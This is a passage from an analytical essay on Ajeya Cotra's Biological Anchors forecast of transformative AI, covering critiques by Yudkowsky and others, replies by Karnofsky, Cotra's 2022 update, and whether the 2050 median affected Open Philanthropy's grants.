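He expected an earlier date because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route. Thirty years is a long time in a busy field, so either the methods of 2021 would lead to AGI fairly soon, or somebody would find better ones before 2050. He also argued from the anchors that the compute needed for AGI should lie between the amount needed to rerun evolution, about 10⁴³ operations, and the amount needed to run a single brain. Modern training methods had already brought it about ten orders of magnitude below evolution,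 and he expected new ideas to reduce it further.

Yudkowsky also found the date suspicious because it fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always forecast AGI for thirty years from now. He suggested that adjustable parameters such as algorithmic progress had let Cotra arrive at the usual thirty years.

### The replies

Karnofsky replied three weeks later, arguing mainly that Cotra had estimated when developers could afford one very expensive way to build TAI with the methods of 2020, and had never assumed that they would build it that way. By then somebody might well have done so or found a cheaper way, so he saw her date as closer to a soft upper limit than to a prediction of how AI would develop. He also thought it was too early to be confident that a new paradigm would replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly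 a decade.

He did not accept the comparison with watts either. He would have been interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had reached roughly insect-like abilities at an insect's power consumption. He thought computation, unlike power, had this kind of record.

The history of earlier forecasts was also less damning than Yudkowsky made it sound. Commenting on his essay, Christiano called its account of Moravec uncharitable and probably a misreading. Other commenters quoted a passage in which Moravec expected machines to match humans in 40 years, which would be 2028. On that reading, Moravec's prediction, which the dialogue presents as the first failed forecast, may turn out to be unusually accurate.

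The evidence for Platt's law is also weak. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and *Biological Anchors* reports that the line didn't match the law well. The match improved when he left out every forecast later than 2100, and the median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years away. Karnofsky added that he knew several people who had read Cotra's report and expected TAI within 15 years, so her model did not lead everyone to the same forecast.

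Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, wrote the most popular comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that computing power probably explained most of the progress, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the amount of human research had grown by only a few. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find new methods. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, objected that no amount of computing power would make a 1960s-style chatbot as good as GPT-3. Mark Xu defended Shulman's view, replying that each method benefits from more computing power only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. If so, AI as a whole can keep improving smoothly with computing power even though each method eventually stalls.

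Christiano tested this with chess programs. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation. With modern hardware, it could have spent over 1,000 times less money. But old software could hardly have reached the 2015 standard on any hardware. So how important algorithms seem depends on the level of performance one picks. Cotra's figure had the same problem, because it came from matching a classifier that was already eight years old.

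Alexander took a middle position in *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky had persuaded him to be less certain, but he doubted that new methods would necessarily bring the date forward. They might need more computation, just as deep learning needed more than what Moravec had imagined. He preferred Shulman's view that new methods appear once there is enough computing power for them, and in the end he barely changed his mind.

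### What has held up

Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's date was too late has held up best. He argued that either deep learning would pay off sooner than Cotra expected or a new paradigm would arrive. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander accepts this argument and says that the first is happening. He sees no new paradigm so far, although some of his critics count test-time compute as one.

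Yudkowsky did worse when he was specific. He guessed in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that scaling up the GPT design would stall at about the level of GPT-4. AI models have since gone far beyond that, but partly because developers changed how they train and use them, so the guess never got a clean test. He didn't expect much from mixture-of-experts designs, which turned out to be among the larger known improvements. (He also said that he wouldn't have mentioned them if he had thought them promising, to avoid speeding up AI.)

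His claim that the anchors carry no information is harder to judge. Computing power has been a good guide to progress since 2020, as Cotra and Shulman expected. That supports forecasting from computing power, but it doesn't show that we can use brains or genomes to estimate how much computing power TAI needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, kept the rest of Cotra's model and replaced her anchors with his own estimates.

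The two sides largely agreed about the direction of the error. Cotra wrote in the report that her probabilities should in principle be too low, because she had modelled only one of many routes to TAI. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. Cotra still treated the results as a central estimate, because she thought other sources of error pushed the opposite way. Readers in 2020 could therefore see that TAI might well come earlier than the report estimated, but not how much earlier.

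### Did social pressure fix the date first?

One commenter under Alexander's 2026 post doubts that the parameters mattered at all and thinks social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, the commenter argues, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributes this to the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not to deceit, and suspects the same of a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. Cotra and Carlsmith both later changed their estimates in the direction opinion around them was moving.

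Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less. Cotra had used the only existing study of algorithmic progress, so she had little room to choose another number, and her other parameters were more or less right. Even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down, the forecast would have been far too late.

He is right that the available figures couldn't have produced today's dates. But Cotra had more room to assume faster progress than he allows. She knew of Grace's study, her main source contained faster rates for other tasks, and she chose to round towards slower progress.

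A mild version of the charge doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. Karnofsky wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to make their estimates more conservative because they felt the burden of proof was on people who expected TAI soon. He presented this as a reasonable rule for extraordinary claims. But it means the date reflected this adjustment as well as the calculation, and the adjustment was in the direction that now looks wrong.

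The stronger version is difficult to test. A 2050 date was respectable. *Biological Anchors* notes a median of 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus and one of 2062 in a survey of 352 AI experts by Grace and colleagues. Forecasters would agree like this if they were copying each other, but also if they were reasoning well from the same evidence. Their motives don't settle the question either, because people have also accused forecasters of predicting AGI too soon in the hope of living to see it. The commenter admits that the hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

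### Cotra's 2022 update as a test

In August 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She put the probability by 2050 at 60%, and her median was now 2040. If new events had persuaded her, her original median might have been a fair reading of the evidence in 2020, but if she had mostly thought of better arguments, she could in principle have thought of them earlier.

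Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The last column of the table is a judgement about each of them.

| Reason for an earlier date | Available in 2020? |
|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would be enough, because it could then quickly develop AI that automates the rest of science | Yes, as an argument |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so training with short horizons looks more plausible | Yes, as an argument |
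| A language model scaled up to roughly brain size deserves its own anchor, with a horizon of about one second | Yes; she had thought of it but given it little prominence |
| Investment, and AI itself, will speed up research beyond past trends | Yes; the report briefly mentioned such an improvement |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale and didn't hit a wall | No |
| Progress on some benchmarks was faster than forecasters had predicted | No |
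| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Yes, as a fact about 2020 |

The first reason makes the largest difference. Suppose people would need ten years to get from some point to AI that can do science. If AI makes AI research ten times faster from that point on, the same progress would take one year. Cotra credited Shulman, Christiano and others with helping her see this.

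Some developments suggested that transformative AI would arrive later. The 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that large models need more training data than Cotra had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to make money from language models. She gave these developments much less weight than the ones that suggested an earlier arrival.

The commenter who suspects social pressure takes Cotra's update as evidence of it. Cotra said her changes came largely from thinking and talking to people rather than from events, and none of them was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So there were several reasonable ways besides assuming faster algorithmic progress to get an earlier date from the model, and also several ways to keep a late one. The commenter sees no clear reason why more thinking should have moved her in the same direction as the people around her.

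Cotra's defenders can read the same list as evidence that she corrected herself in public within two years and said which assumption she was changing each time. If social pressure had fixed her conclusion, her reasons would more likely have been vaguer. But the list supports the critics' view that she could have avoided the mistake, since five of the seven reasons, including the four she considered most important, required no news from after 2020.

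Cotra described pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which was a reason to change her mind slowly. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years she had constantly been told that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. She admitted that she should have been more curious about economists and other outsiders, who mostly thought her dates were too early. If social pressure explains the update, it came from her own circle, and in 2020 it must have been weaker or pushed her towards later dates. She says that very short timelines did become much more common in that circle between the two forecasts.

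In her update, Cotra also did not single out what Alexander considers the main error, that her basic rate of algorithmic progress was too low. She wrote that she hadn't put "very much thought" into her forecasts of algorithms, chip prices and spending, and she proposed a better way to model how research speeds up. But she moved the median by ten years mostly for other reasons.

### When does averaging rough estimates help?

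The reply to Alexander that appeared on LessWrong in February 2026 revived the argument about method. Its author accepts that multiplying rough guesses often works, and tries it on the number of car dealerships in the United States. Suppose 300 million people each buy a car every five years, a sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, salespeople work 2,000 hours a year, and a dealership employs ten of them. That makes 6,000 dealerships. If each of the five numbers is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is:

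2^√5 ≈ 4.7

The true figure, according to the author, is 60,000. The guess was too low by a factor of ten because the errors didn't cancel. The author assumed that dealerships had more salespeople than they do, that sales took less time, and that staff were always busy with customers, and each mistake lowered the estimate. Cotra may have had the same bad luck. Alexander says that her smaller errors all pointed in the same direction as the big one.

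The LessWrong author thinks averaging several estimates can help in two situations. In the first, two studies use different methods to measure the same thing, such as how many lives malaria nets save, and their average is less noisy than either result. In the second, a forecaster doesn't know which of several realistic things will happen, such as which malaria drug the United Nations will choose, and can weigh the possibilities. In both situations, each estimate has to make sense by itself.

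The author objects to the evolution anchor, which includes the neural computation of countless nematodes. Alexander defends it on the grounds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. In a deliberately exaggerated comparison, the author describes an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance that Christ returns and abolishes work, and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and make everyone rich. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast.

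Strange anchors are a reason to check the sensible ones more carefully, but they don't show that the sensible ones are wrong. The more serious problem is that all six anchors use the same rate for yearly growth in effective compute. Using six anchors can reduce the error in the distance to TAI if their errors are independent, but it can't reduce an error in a rate they share. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth has been about two and a half times as fast as Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, so at constant growth every anchor's date would be about two and a half times too far away. It therefore proved little that four of the six gave dates near 2050, since the shared rate could make them all wrong together.

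One commenter on the LessWrong reply would not have published a median. In 2015 the commenter was asked to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter wrote a report that explained this and set out how to respond to different developments. Cotra could have done something similar by publishing a separate date for each plausible rate of algorithmic progress. Open Philanthropy would still have had to decide how much weight to give each date, but its staff would have seen how much the forecast depended on that rate, which was the input she had studied least.

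## How could a 2050 median have misled people?

A forecast that is decades too late does harm only if people act on it. Critics say Cotra's 2050 date led funders to pay for slower and less useful work, and led their audience to take more urgent warnings less seriously. The critics have better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

### Yudkowsky's accusation

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked insiders to refute a claim he had often made in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) had used invalid reasoning to reach bad estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely catastrophe was. He also believed that these views were "in control of funding" and that the foundation had publicly promoted them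 at the expense of saner ones.

He used Cotra's report as his example of the bad dates and Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% as his example for the odds. He called Carlsmith's estimate a case of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies these to get a small one. For instance, six steps at 60% each come to about 5%.

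He said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that people who predicted earlier dates or higher odds of ruin had decided where substantial money went, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It wasn't enough that the foundation let its staff disagree or invited dissenters to give talks.

To explain the harm, Yudkowsky imagines a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Somebody is yelling at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a person in a much more expensive suit announces that, according to expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week, and a 25% chance that this would do real harm, such as making passengers swim to their next destination. The speaker acknowledges some danger but gives the passengers a respectable reason to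 stay where they are, so a mild warning from somebody important may do more to keep them there than silence would have.

### How good is the evidence?

The claim that the forecast controlled funding rests on Yudkowsky's account of a conversation. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view, and that his institute should expect funding decisions to start from roughly that view. He doesn't say who told him or when. A commenter with some inside knowledge, writing on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized what the foundation believed in 2020. That supports the account of the foundation's beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs determined its grants. Several commenters who know the staff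 say that they chose most grants with an earlier arrival of transformative AI in mind.

A 2050 median could have drowned out more urgent voices, because some people did expect AGI sooner. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The participants each plotted their probabilities for AGI without seeing the others' plots. Ord listed eight medians, which ranged from 2024 to 2079, and six of them were earlier than 2036. These results are evidence against Yudkowsky's account of Oxford, as Ord argued. They also show that Cotra's report spread a later date than many well-informed people had held three years before.

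Some of those people kept their views quiet. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected AGI within 10 to 20 years. A LessWrong commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it. The speakers took early dates seriously but didn't want anyone to repeat this, because they feared that others would see AI as important to get involved in but not as dangerous. If such secrecy was common, outsiders mostly saw the late date. But this is one anonymous recollection of one event, which took place before Cotra started her report.

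Open Philanthropy hardly promoted the report. Cotra told Filan that she left it as a draft partly because she was sick of working on it, and partly because some people she respected worried that an official-looking version would spread on Twitter and attract investment in more powerful AI. The commenter with inside knowledge thought that Open Philanthropy published such reports to improve the discussion, and didn't recall it campaigning for a particular date.

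The same commenter did think that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, more for its reputation for good thinking than for its money. The ship comparison depends only on deference, since the person in the suit doesn't have to campaign. But Yudkowsky doesn't name anyone who was about to act on an urgent warning and relaxed after hearing about Cotra's median.

Yudkowsky's claim about research has the weakest support. He says that when a funder offers money on the premise that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, it tends to get papers that do more harm than good. When another commenter asked why a funder's attitude should spoil the work of earnest researchers, Yudkowsky answered that the funder selects people who suit it, and that researchers know implicitly which conclusions will keep them funded. He had no estimate of how much each effect contributes.

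Yudkowsky's only example is a funder that can hire superforecasters and be told that AI has a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. He probably meant the XPT, but Open Philanthropy says that it provided no funding specifically for that tournament, and that it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later research only in December 2022, after the tournament had ended. The forecasters may have been badly wrong, but they are a poor example of people telling a funder what it had paid to hear. To support the claim, he would need to name a paper, the grant that funded it and the harm the paper caused.

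The February 2026 reply to Alexander on LessWrong makes the broadest accusation, that the report "probably made the EAs' policies worse". It doesn't specify which policies or how, so the accusation can't be tested.

### Should Cotra have published a median at all?

The commenter on that reply who once refused to estimate the market for carbon fibre thinks the calculation had some value as a private exercise for people who understood its limits. But he thinks it was a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. He bases this judgement about readers on experience in his own job. Cotra had partly anticipated this problem when she asked people not to share the charts without the text. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably not have objected if the foundation had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on.

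Caveats can also mislead readers in ways Cotra couldn't easily prevent. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander complains that many critics found flaws in the model, concluded that the date was uncertain, and kept assuming that everything was fine. An uncertain date is no reason to relax, because the true date could be earlier as well as later.

Two LessWrong commenters argued under Yudkowsky's post about how much a shaky model should change anyone's views. One, who defended Open Philanthropy, conceded that the argument from biology was in some sense crazy but thought it better than the alternatives. On this view, people who start with hardly any idea of when AGI will arrive can reasonably learn a lot from a rough argument. The other replied that somebody can find a crazy argument for AGI arriving in any given year, so finding one more should change people's views very little, even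 if it is the most detailed argument available.

The defender replied that he gave Cotra's approach a medium chance of being a good way to think about the problem, which is more than one would give a crazy argument. He also listed ways to misuse it. A reader might adopt the model's probabilities directly, stop looking for other arguments, or do something that would turn out very badly in a situation that was unlikely under the model but still quite possible. Someone who gave up urgent work because of the 2050 median could be making all three mistakes.

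### Work that takes decades to pay off

A late date favours work that produces most of its value a decade or more after it is funded, such as training doctoral students. A student who started in 2020 would typically finish around 2026 and might lead a research group in the early 2030s. That person would have nearly two decades as a senior researcher, and could train a further generation, if transformative AI came in 2050. If it came in 2032, the funder would have paid mostly for coursework and a thesis.

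Building an academic field is slower again, because a new subject needs professorships, conferences and journals before it can attract students on its own. Some theoretical programmes work on a similar scale. Yudkowsky's own institute spent years on the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason, which could help to make AI safe only if there was time to finish the theory and then apply it to real systems. (Its staff mostly didn't share the 2050 date, so people can choose slow work for other reasons, for example because they think that nothing quicker would succeed.)

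Saving money also takes a long time to pay off. Before the report, Cotra worked on what Open Philanthropy called the "last dollar", an estimate of how much good the foundation would do with the final dollar it ever spent. She told Filan that the foundation should fund everything that does more good than that and nothing that does less, because any extra spending now uses up that final dollar. A late date for AI makes saving more attractive, because the money has longer to grow and funders have longer to learn what works. If AI arrives early, they may still be holding the money when it can no longer help.

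Filan asked her what would change if transformative AI were plausible in 40 to 80 years but not before. She said that working with high-school students would become more attractive, as would efforts that might take a generation to have an effect, such as influencing political parties and teaching careful reasoning. The foundation would talk much less about AI, and the people to reach would be those whose children might become AI researchers in 25 or 30 years, rather than current machine learning researchers.

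An early date for transformative AI favours different work from a later one. Cotra said that if it might be 10 to 20 years away, there is a good chance of knowing which institutions will build it and which designs they will use. Funders can then pay for research on those designs and advice to those institutions. Most of that work would be out of date by 2050.

### Why the early tail matters more than the median

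People who believed the 2050 median should not necessarily have chosen slow work. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether there was a compelling case that transformative AI was "pretty plausible, tens of percent" within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation would put more money into AI risk and spend it on more specific projects, even if a later arrival was more likely.

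A small example with invented payoffs shows why. Suppose fast work is worth 10 if transformative AI comes early, say by 2036, and 1 if it comes late. Slow work is worth 0 if it comes early and 3 if it comes late. If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected values are:

Fast work = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

Slow work = 0p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

Fast work is better when 1 + 9p is greater than 3 − 3p, or when p, the chance of early arrival, is above 1 in 6 (about 17%). The median doesn't appear in this calculation. If two people both have a median of 2050, but one gives early arrival a 5% chance and the other 30%, only the second should choose fast work.

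The table puts some real estimates for 2036 into the example.

| Chance of TAI by 2036 | Whose figure | Fast work | Slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Karnofsky's minimum | 1.90 | 2.70 |
| 15% | Cotra's report | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| 20% | Cotra's spreadsheet, as she read it to Filan | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| 35% | Cotra's 2022 update | 4.15 | 1.95 |

With these payoffs, slow work is the better choice under Cotra's written figure, and fast work is better under the one she read from her spreadsheet. Both figures came from her model, and hardly anybody would have noticed the difference between them. Other changes she tried in the interview mattered about as much. The spreadsheet's 20% rose to 25% if spending on training doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, and fell to 12% with no algorithmic progress. Starting with budgets of $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the chance of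 arrival within five years from 3% to 10%.

The early tail also depended on two of Cotra's assumptions. She gave less weight to the possibilities in which AI was cheap to train, because of her judgement about markets, and she expected AI to become lucrative before it became transformative. She told Filan that without these assumptions her dates would have been at least about five years earlier, and perhaps ten. People who expected AI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view from the start, and she agreed that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely.

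An error near the threshold can reverse the decision without reducing the payoff much. Someone who chooses slow work because they believe the chance is 15% gets 2.40 instead of 2.80 if the true chance is 20%. If the true chance is 35%, the same choice gives 1.95 instead of 4.15, a loss of more than half. So the case for harm holds only if the early tail was far too low, or if a great many people were just on the wrong side of the threshold.

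The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If fast work is worth 5 in the early case instead of 10, it is better only when the chance of early arrival is above 29%. If it is worth 20, a chance of just over 9% is enough. Several people who defend Open Philanthropy say that safety work can make the most difference if AI arrives early, which amounts to choosing a high payoff for that case. A funder can also divide its money, and the first few urgent projects are probably worth more than the fiftieth. In practice, the chance of early arrival should therefore affect how much goes to each kind of work, and the decision is less abrupt than in the example.

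Even so, people disagreed about whether dates mattered much in practice. In the comments on Cotra's 2022 update, one person thought that disagreements about timelines within effective altruism rarely affected important decisions. Another wanted her to give more probability to the late 2020s, because when AI may be so close, a few years could change what people ought to do.

### Karnofsky's bounds

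In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky thought that people should use the report without taking its median as a best guess. A climate model combines estimates of each major influence on temperature into a prediction, but Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, such as new training methods or a shortage of suitable data. In his view, it therefore can't identify the most likely year. He used it instead to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend.

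| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

His estimate for 2060 shows how he arrived at such numbers. By then, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford enormous training runs and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived. On most subjects he would then put the probability at 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% to allow for the burden of proof.

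Someone who read the report as Karnofsky did would have had little reason for complacency. The lower limit on the chance of arrival by 2036 makes it unreasonable to ignore the possibility of early arrival, and Karnofsky used it to argue that people should take the prospect of an AI transformation this century seriously. He also thought the report somewhat understated that chance, since profits from AI could attract more investment, which would bring better AI and more profits.

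But Karnofsky also set an upper limit, writing that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. Six of the eight medians in Ord's exercise were earlier than 2036, so most of that group would have fallen outside his range, unless they expected the economic transformation to come well after AGI. The bounds discouraged the most urgent views as well as the most relaxed ones. For a critic who thinks the urgent views were roughly right, the upper limit is a better example of harm than the median.

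Readers who took the 2050 median as Cotra's opinion of the date were more or less right, because the model's probabilities were close to her own view at the time. But Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model was a tool for informing people's estimates of the date, and that Cotra had presented it that way.

### Does conceding 10% help?

In his 2025 post, Yudkowsky rejects the defence that Open Philanthropy always allowed that AGI might arrive early. He writes that public statements conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 don't excuse the foundation. He sees those statements as a clear example of the damage, and he modelled the post's passenger in the expensive suit on them.

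Part of his objection is about how people hear such a number. The calculation with payoffs applies to people who multiply each probability by what is at stake. Others who hear a respected institution put the chance at 10% may conclude that it probably won't happen, and feel reassured. That is a reasonable guess about some listeners, but it fits the foundation less well, because its staff had asked for the early tail intending to use it.

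The comparison also assumes that the ship is visibly sinking. In 2020 nobody had such clear evidence about AI, and the person shouting about lifeboats could have been wrong. Yudkowsky allowed that the passenger in the suit might be excused if he also urged people to prepare for an early sinking, depending on what would have happened without him. A commenter answered that to fit Open Philanthropy, the passenger would also have to be one of the main people acting on the possibility of an early sinking.

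Yudkowsky's objection is stronger if the 10% was much too low. Alexander points out that Cotra's model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by what is now the median forecast date. At 10%, slow work comes out ahead under the invented payoffs, 2.70 to 1.90. So a funder who ignored the 2050 median and carefully weighed the chance of early AGI could still have chosen wrongly.

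## Did the report change what was funded and researched?

The report probably didn't change Open Philanthropy's own grants much. The foundation had been betting on the possibility of early AI since 2016, and Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI work until 2022, already expected TAI about ten years later than Cotra did. The report may have had more influence outside the foundation, where many people trusted its staff to have thought the question through.

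Much of the public argument about this took place in December 2025 in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post in which Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong. The participants were recalling decisions and conversations from years earlier, and most had something at stake. Karnofsky was defending his own record, Yudkowsky's institute had wanted the foundation's money, and some who answered Yudkowsky had worked on the foundation's projects or taken its grants. Documents written before the argument deserve more weight than these memories.

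### A bet from 2016

The oldest of these documents is Karnofsky's 2016 post, which put the chance of TAI within 20 years at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, quoted from it under Yudkowsky's post. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief about timelines, but that the belief was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we’re planning to". So the chance of early TAI was already affecting how much the foundation did about AI four years before Cotra's report.

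Cotra then arrived at about 15% for the same year. This was close to what the foundation's staff already assumed, so it gave them little reason to change anything. The foundation would have had a reason to cut back if she had found 2%, or to hurry if she had found 40%.

Berger and Oehlsen, two of the foundation's leaders, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that its early grants supported academic research, set up institutions to study policy and trained people to work on the problem. The foundation began this work in 2015, and they say it chose these grants because hardly anybody knew what would help. The same grants would also suit a funder that expected to have decades, but that isn't the reason they give. They quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the foundation's work on AI governance, said he couldn't tell whether tighter regulation in America and Europe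 would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A funder that doesn't know what would help has good reason to pay people to find out, unless it thinks AI is only a few years away.

The foundation also kept making the same kinds of grants after forecasts had moved earlier than 2050. When Berger and Oehlsen wrote their account in 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2033 for AGI, and the foundation was still paying for fellowships and other programmes to bring people into the field. If the late median had been the main reason for such grants, the foundation would probably have lost interest in them as the date moved closer. Berger and Oehlsen were partly writing to attract other donors, so they had a reason to make the strategy look consistent. They admit that some of the foundation's early views on AI progress,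 which had felt radical, now look "accurate or even conservative", but they don't say that a forecast led to a bad grant.

Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post brought up the foundation's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Cotra started the report two years later, so it can't have influenced that grant.

Karnofsky's own dates also seem to predate the report. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said that his 2021 essay on bounding the date was the best public description of his views at the time, and broadly of his views for several years before. In it he gave TAI a 50% chance by 2060, about ten years after Cotra's median. This supports Yudkowsky's recollection that when the foundation's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they mostly expected AI later than she did. But it also means that Karnofsky, who was in charge of the AI grants, didn't get his late date from her. If her report changed his estimate at all,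 it should have made it slightly earlier.

### Which futures were the grants meant for?

Shlegeris believes that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at futures in which AI came sooner, and was more dangerous, than the headline numbers in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports suggested. He says that many staff thought they could do more good in those futures, and that many also had a median estimate of less than 30 years until AI arrived. He thinks a foundation that did whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away and carried a risk below 10% would have done very different AI safety work from Open Philanthropy's.

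The commenter who had confirmed that a 30-year median fairly summarised the foundation's view in 2020 agreed with Shlegeris about the grants. This commenter had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre that the foundation funded. In their experience, the official-sounding numbers made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everybody wanted to act on the earlier dates anyway.

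MacAskill, commenting on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year median as the foundation's shared view. Most likely, the foundation didn't have much of a shared view, with Karnofsky at 2060, some close advisers expecting AGI within 10 to 20 years, and the rest of the staff in between. Shlegeris similarly says that nobody can talk coherently about what the foundation as a whole believed.

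Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people who expected AI soon ever got to decide where substantial money went. Shlegeris mostly described which futures the staff had in mind when they made grants, and he pointed out that they could have aimed at early AI even if all of them had thought it unlikely. Shlegeris's question is the better one for judging the report's effect on funding, because a grant for urgent research pays for the same research whether the person who approved it expects AI in 2035 or in 2055.

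However, his testimony cites no grant or document apart from the 2016 passage, and he says he backed up only some of his claims. Yudkowsky did not dispute his account in detail, but replied with his complaint about harmful papers and added that the foundation's influence had become strongly harmful after ChatGPT. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his evidence was irrelevant to Yudkowsky's real complaint.

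Grant records are better evidence than people's memories. If the 2050 median drove spending, the share of money going to slow work should have risen after September 2020 and fallen after Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. If staff were planning for early AI all along, the records should not show that rise and fall. The records would still need careful interpretation, because the foundation could fund only people who applied or whom it could find, and the CHAI researcher didn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to take money to spread more urgent views.

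The public list of grants is also incomplete. One commenter searched it for the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, found nothing that looked like his project to commission forecasts of AI progress, and concluded that Open Philanthropy probably hadn't funded the project. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had, and guessed that the grant was missing because the foundation paid the forecasting company Hypermind directly.

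### Karnofsky's defence

In his reply, Karnofsky partly concedes the charge about forecasting. He now gives TAI more than a 50% chance by about 2031, and he accepts that his old forecasts may have been bad, depending on how much of the change he could have foreseen. He also says he knows of very few people who made equally specific public forecasts at the time that proved more accurate, though he credits Kokotajlo for one such exchange.

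He does not accept that a bad forecast leads to bad decisions. He compares himself to a trader, who has to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the risks, but doesn't need a careful probability for every future price. He likewise tried to do only as much forecasting as good decisions required. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing those things.

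If he remembers this correctly, it is the best evidence that the 2050 median did little damage inside the foundation, because somebody planning for three years doesn't much care about the median. But he mentions no grant that came out of the exercise. The range of 10% to 50% is also too wide to determine what to fund. With the invented payoffs from the earlier comparison of fast and slow work, slow work is better at 10% and fast work is far better at 50%, so the foundation must have decided how urgently to act based on something other than the range.

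Karnofsky says that many of the people who predicted the earliest dates for AGI wanted him to put more money into alignment research (work on getting AI to do what people intend) and less effort into policy. Some of them also seemed to want to maximise the amount of money given out, by giving plenty to anything that could plausibly absorb it. He thinks that following their advice would often have led to worse results than what the foundation did. Even assuming that AGI is now a year away, he doesn't wish he had spent more in that way.

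So people with different timelines did want different grants, and he turned down some of what the most urgent group asked for. A report with a median of 2035 might have made those requests harder to refuse, but his stated objection was to the quality of the projects, and he would raise it whatever the timeline. Critics who want to show that the foundation was too slow would make a stronger case by naming good projects it rejected than by arguing about the median. Karnofsky says much the same, and allows that the foundation may have made some bad decisions.

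### What the foundation told Yudkowsky's institute

The most direct evidence that the report affected funding is Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation with foundation staff about his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As he recalls it, MIRI had to address the views in Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports if it wanted money. No commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* denies that the conversation happened.

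If it happened as he remembers, the 2050 date alone seems unlikely to have hurt MIRI. The institute's mathematical work needed a long time to produce results, so a funder who expected to have 30 years should have liked it better than one who expected ten. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a more plausible obstacle, because MIRI's case for its research depended on disaster being likely.

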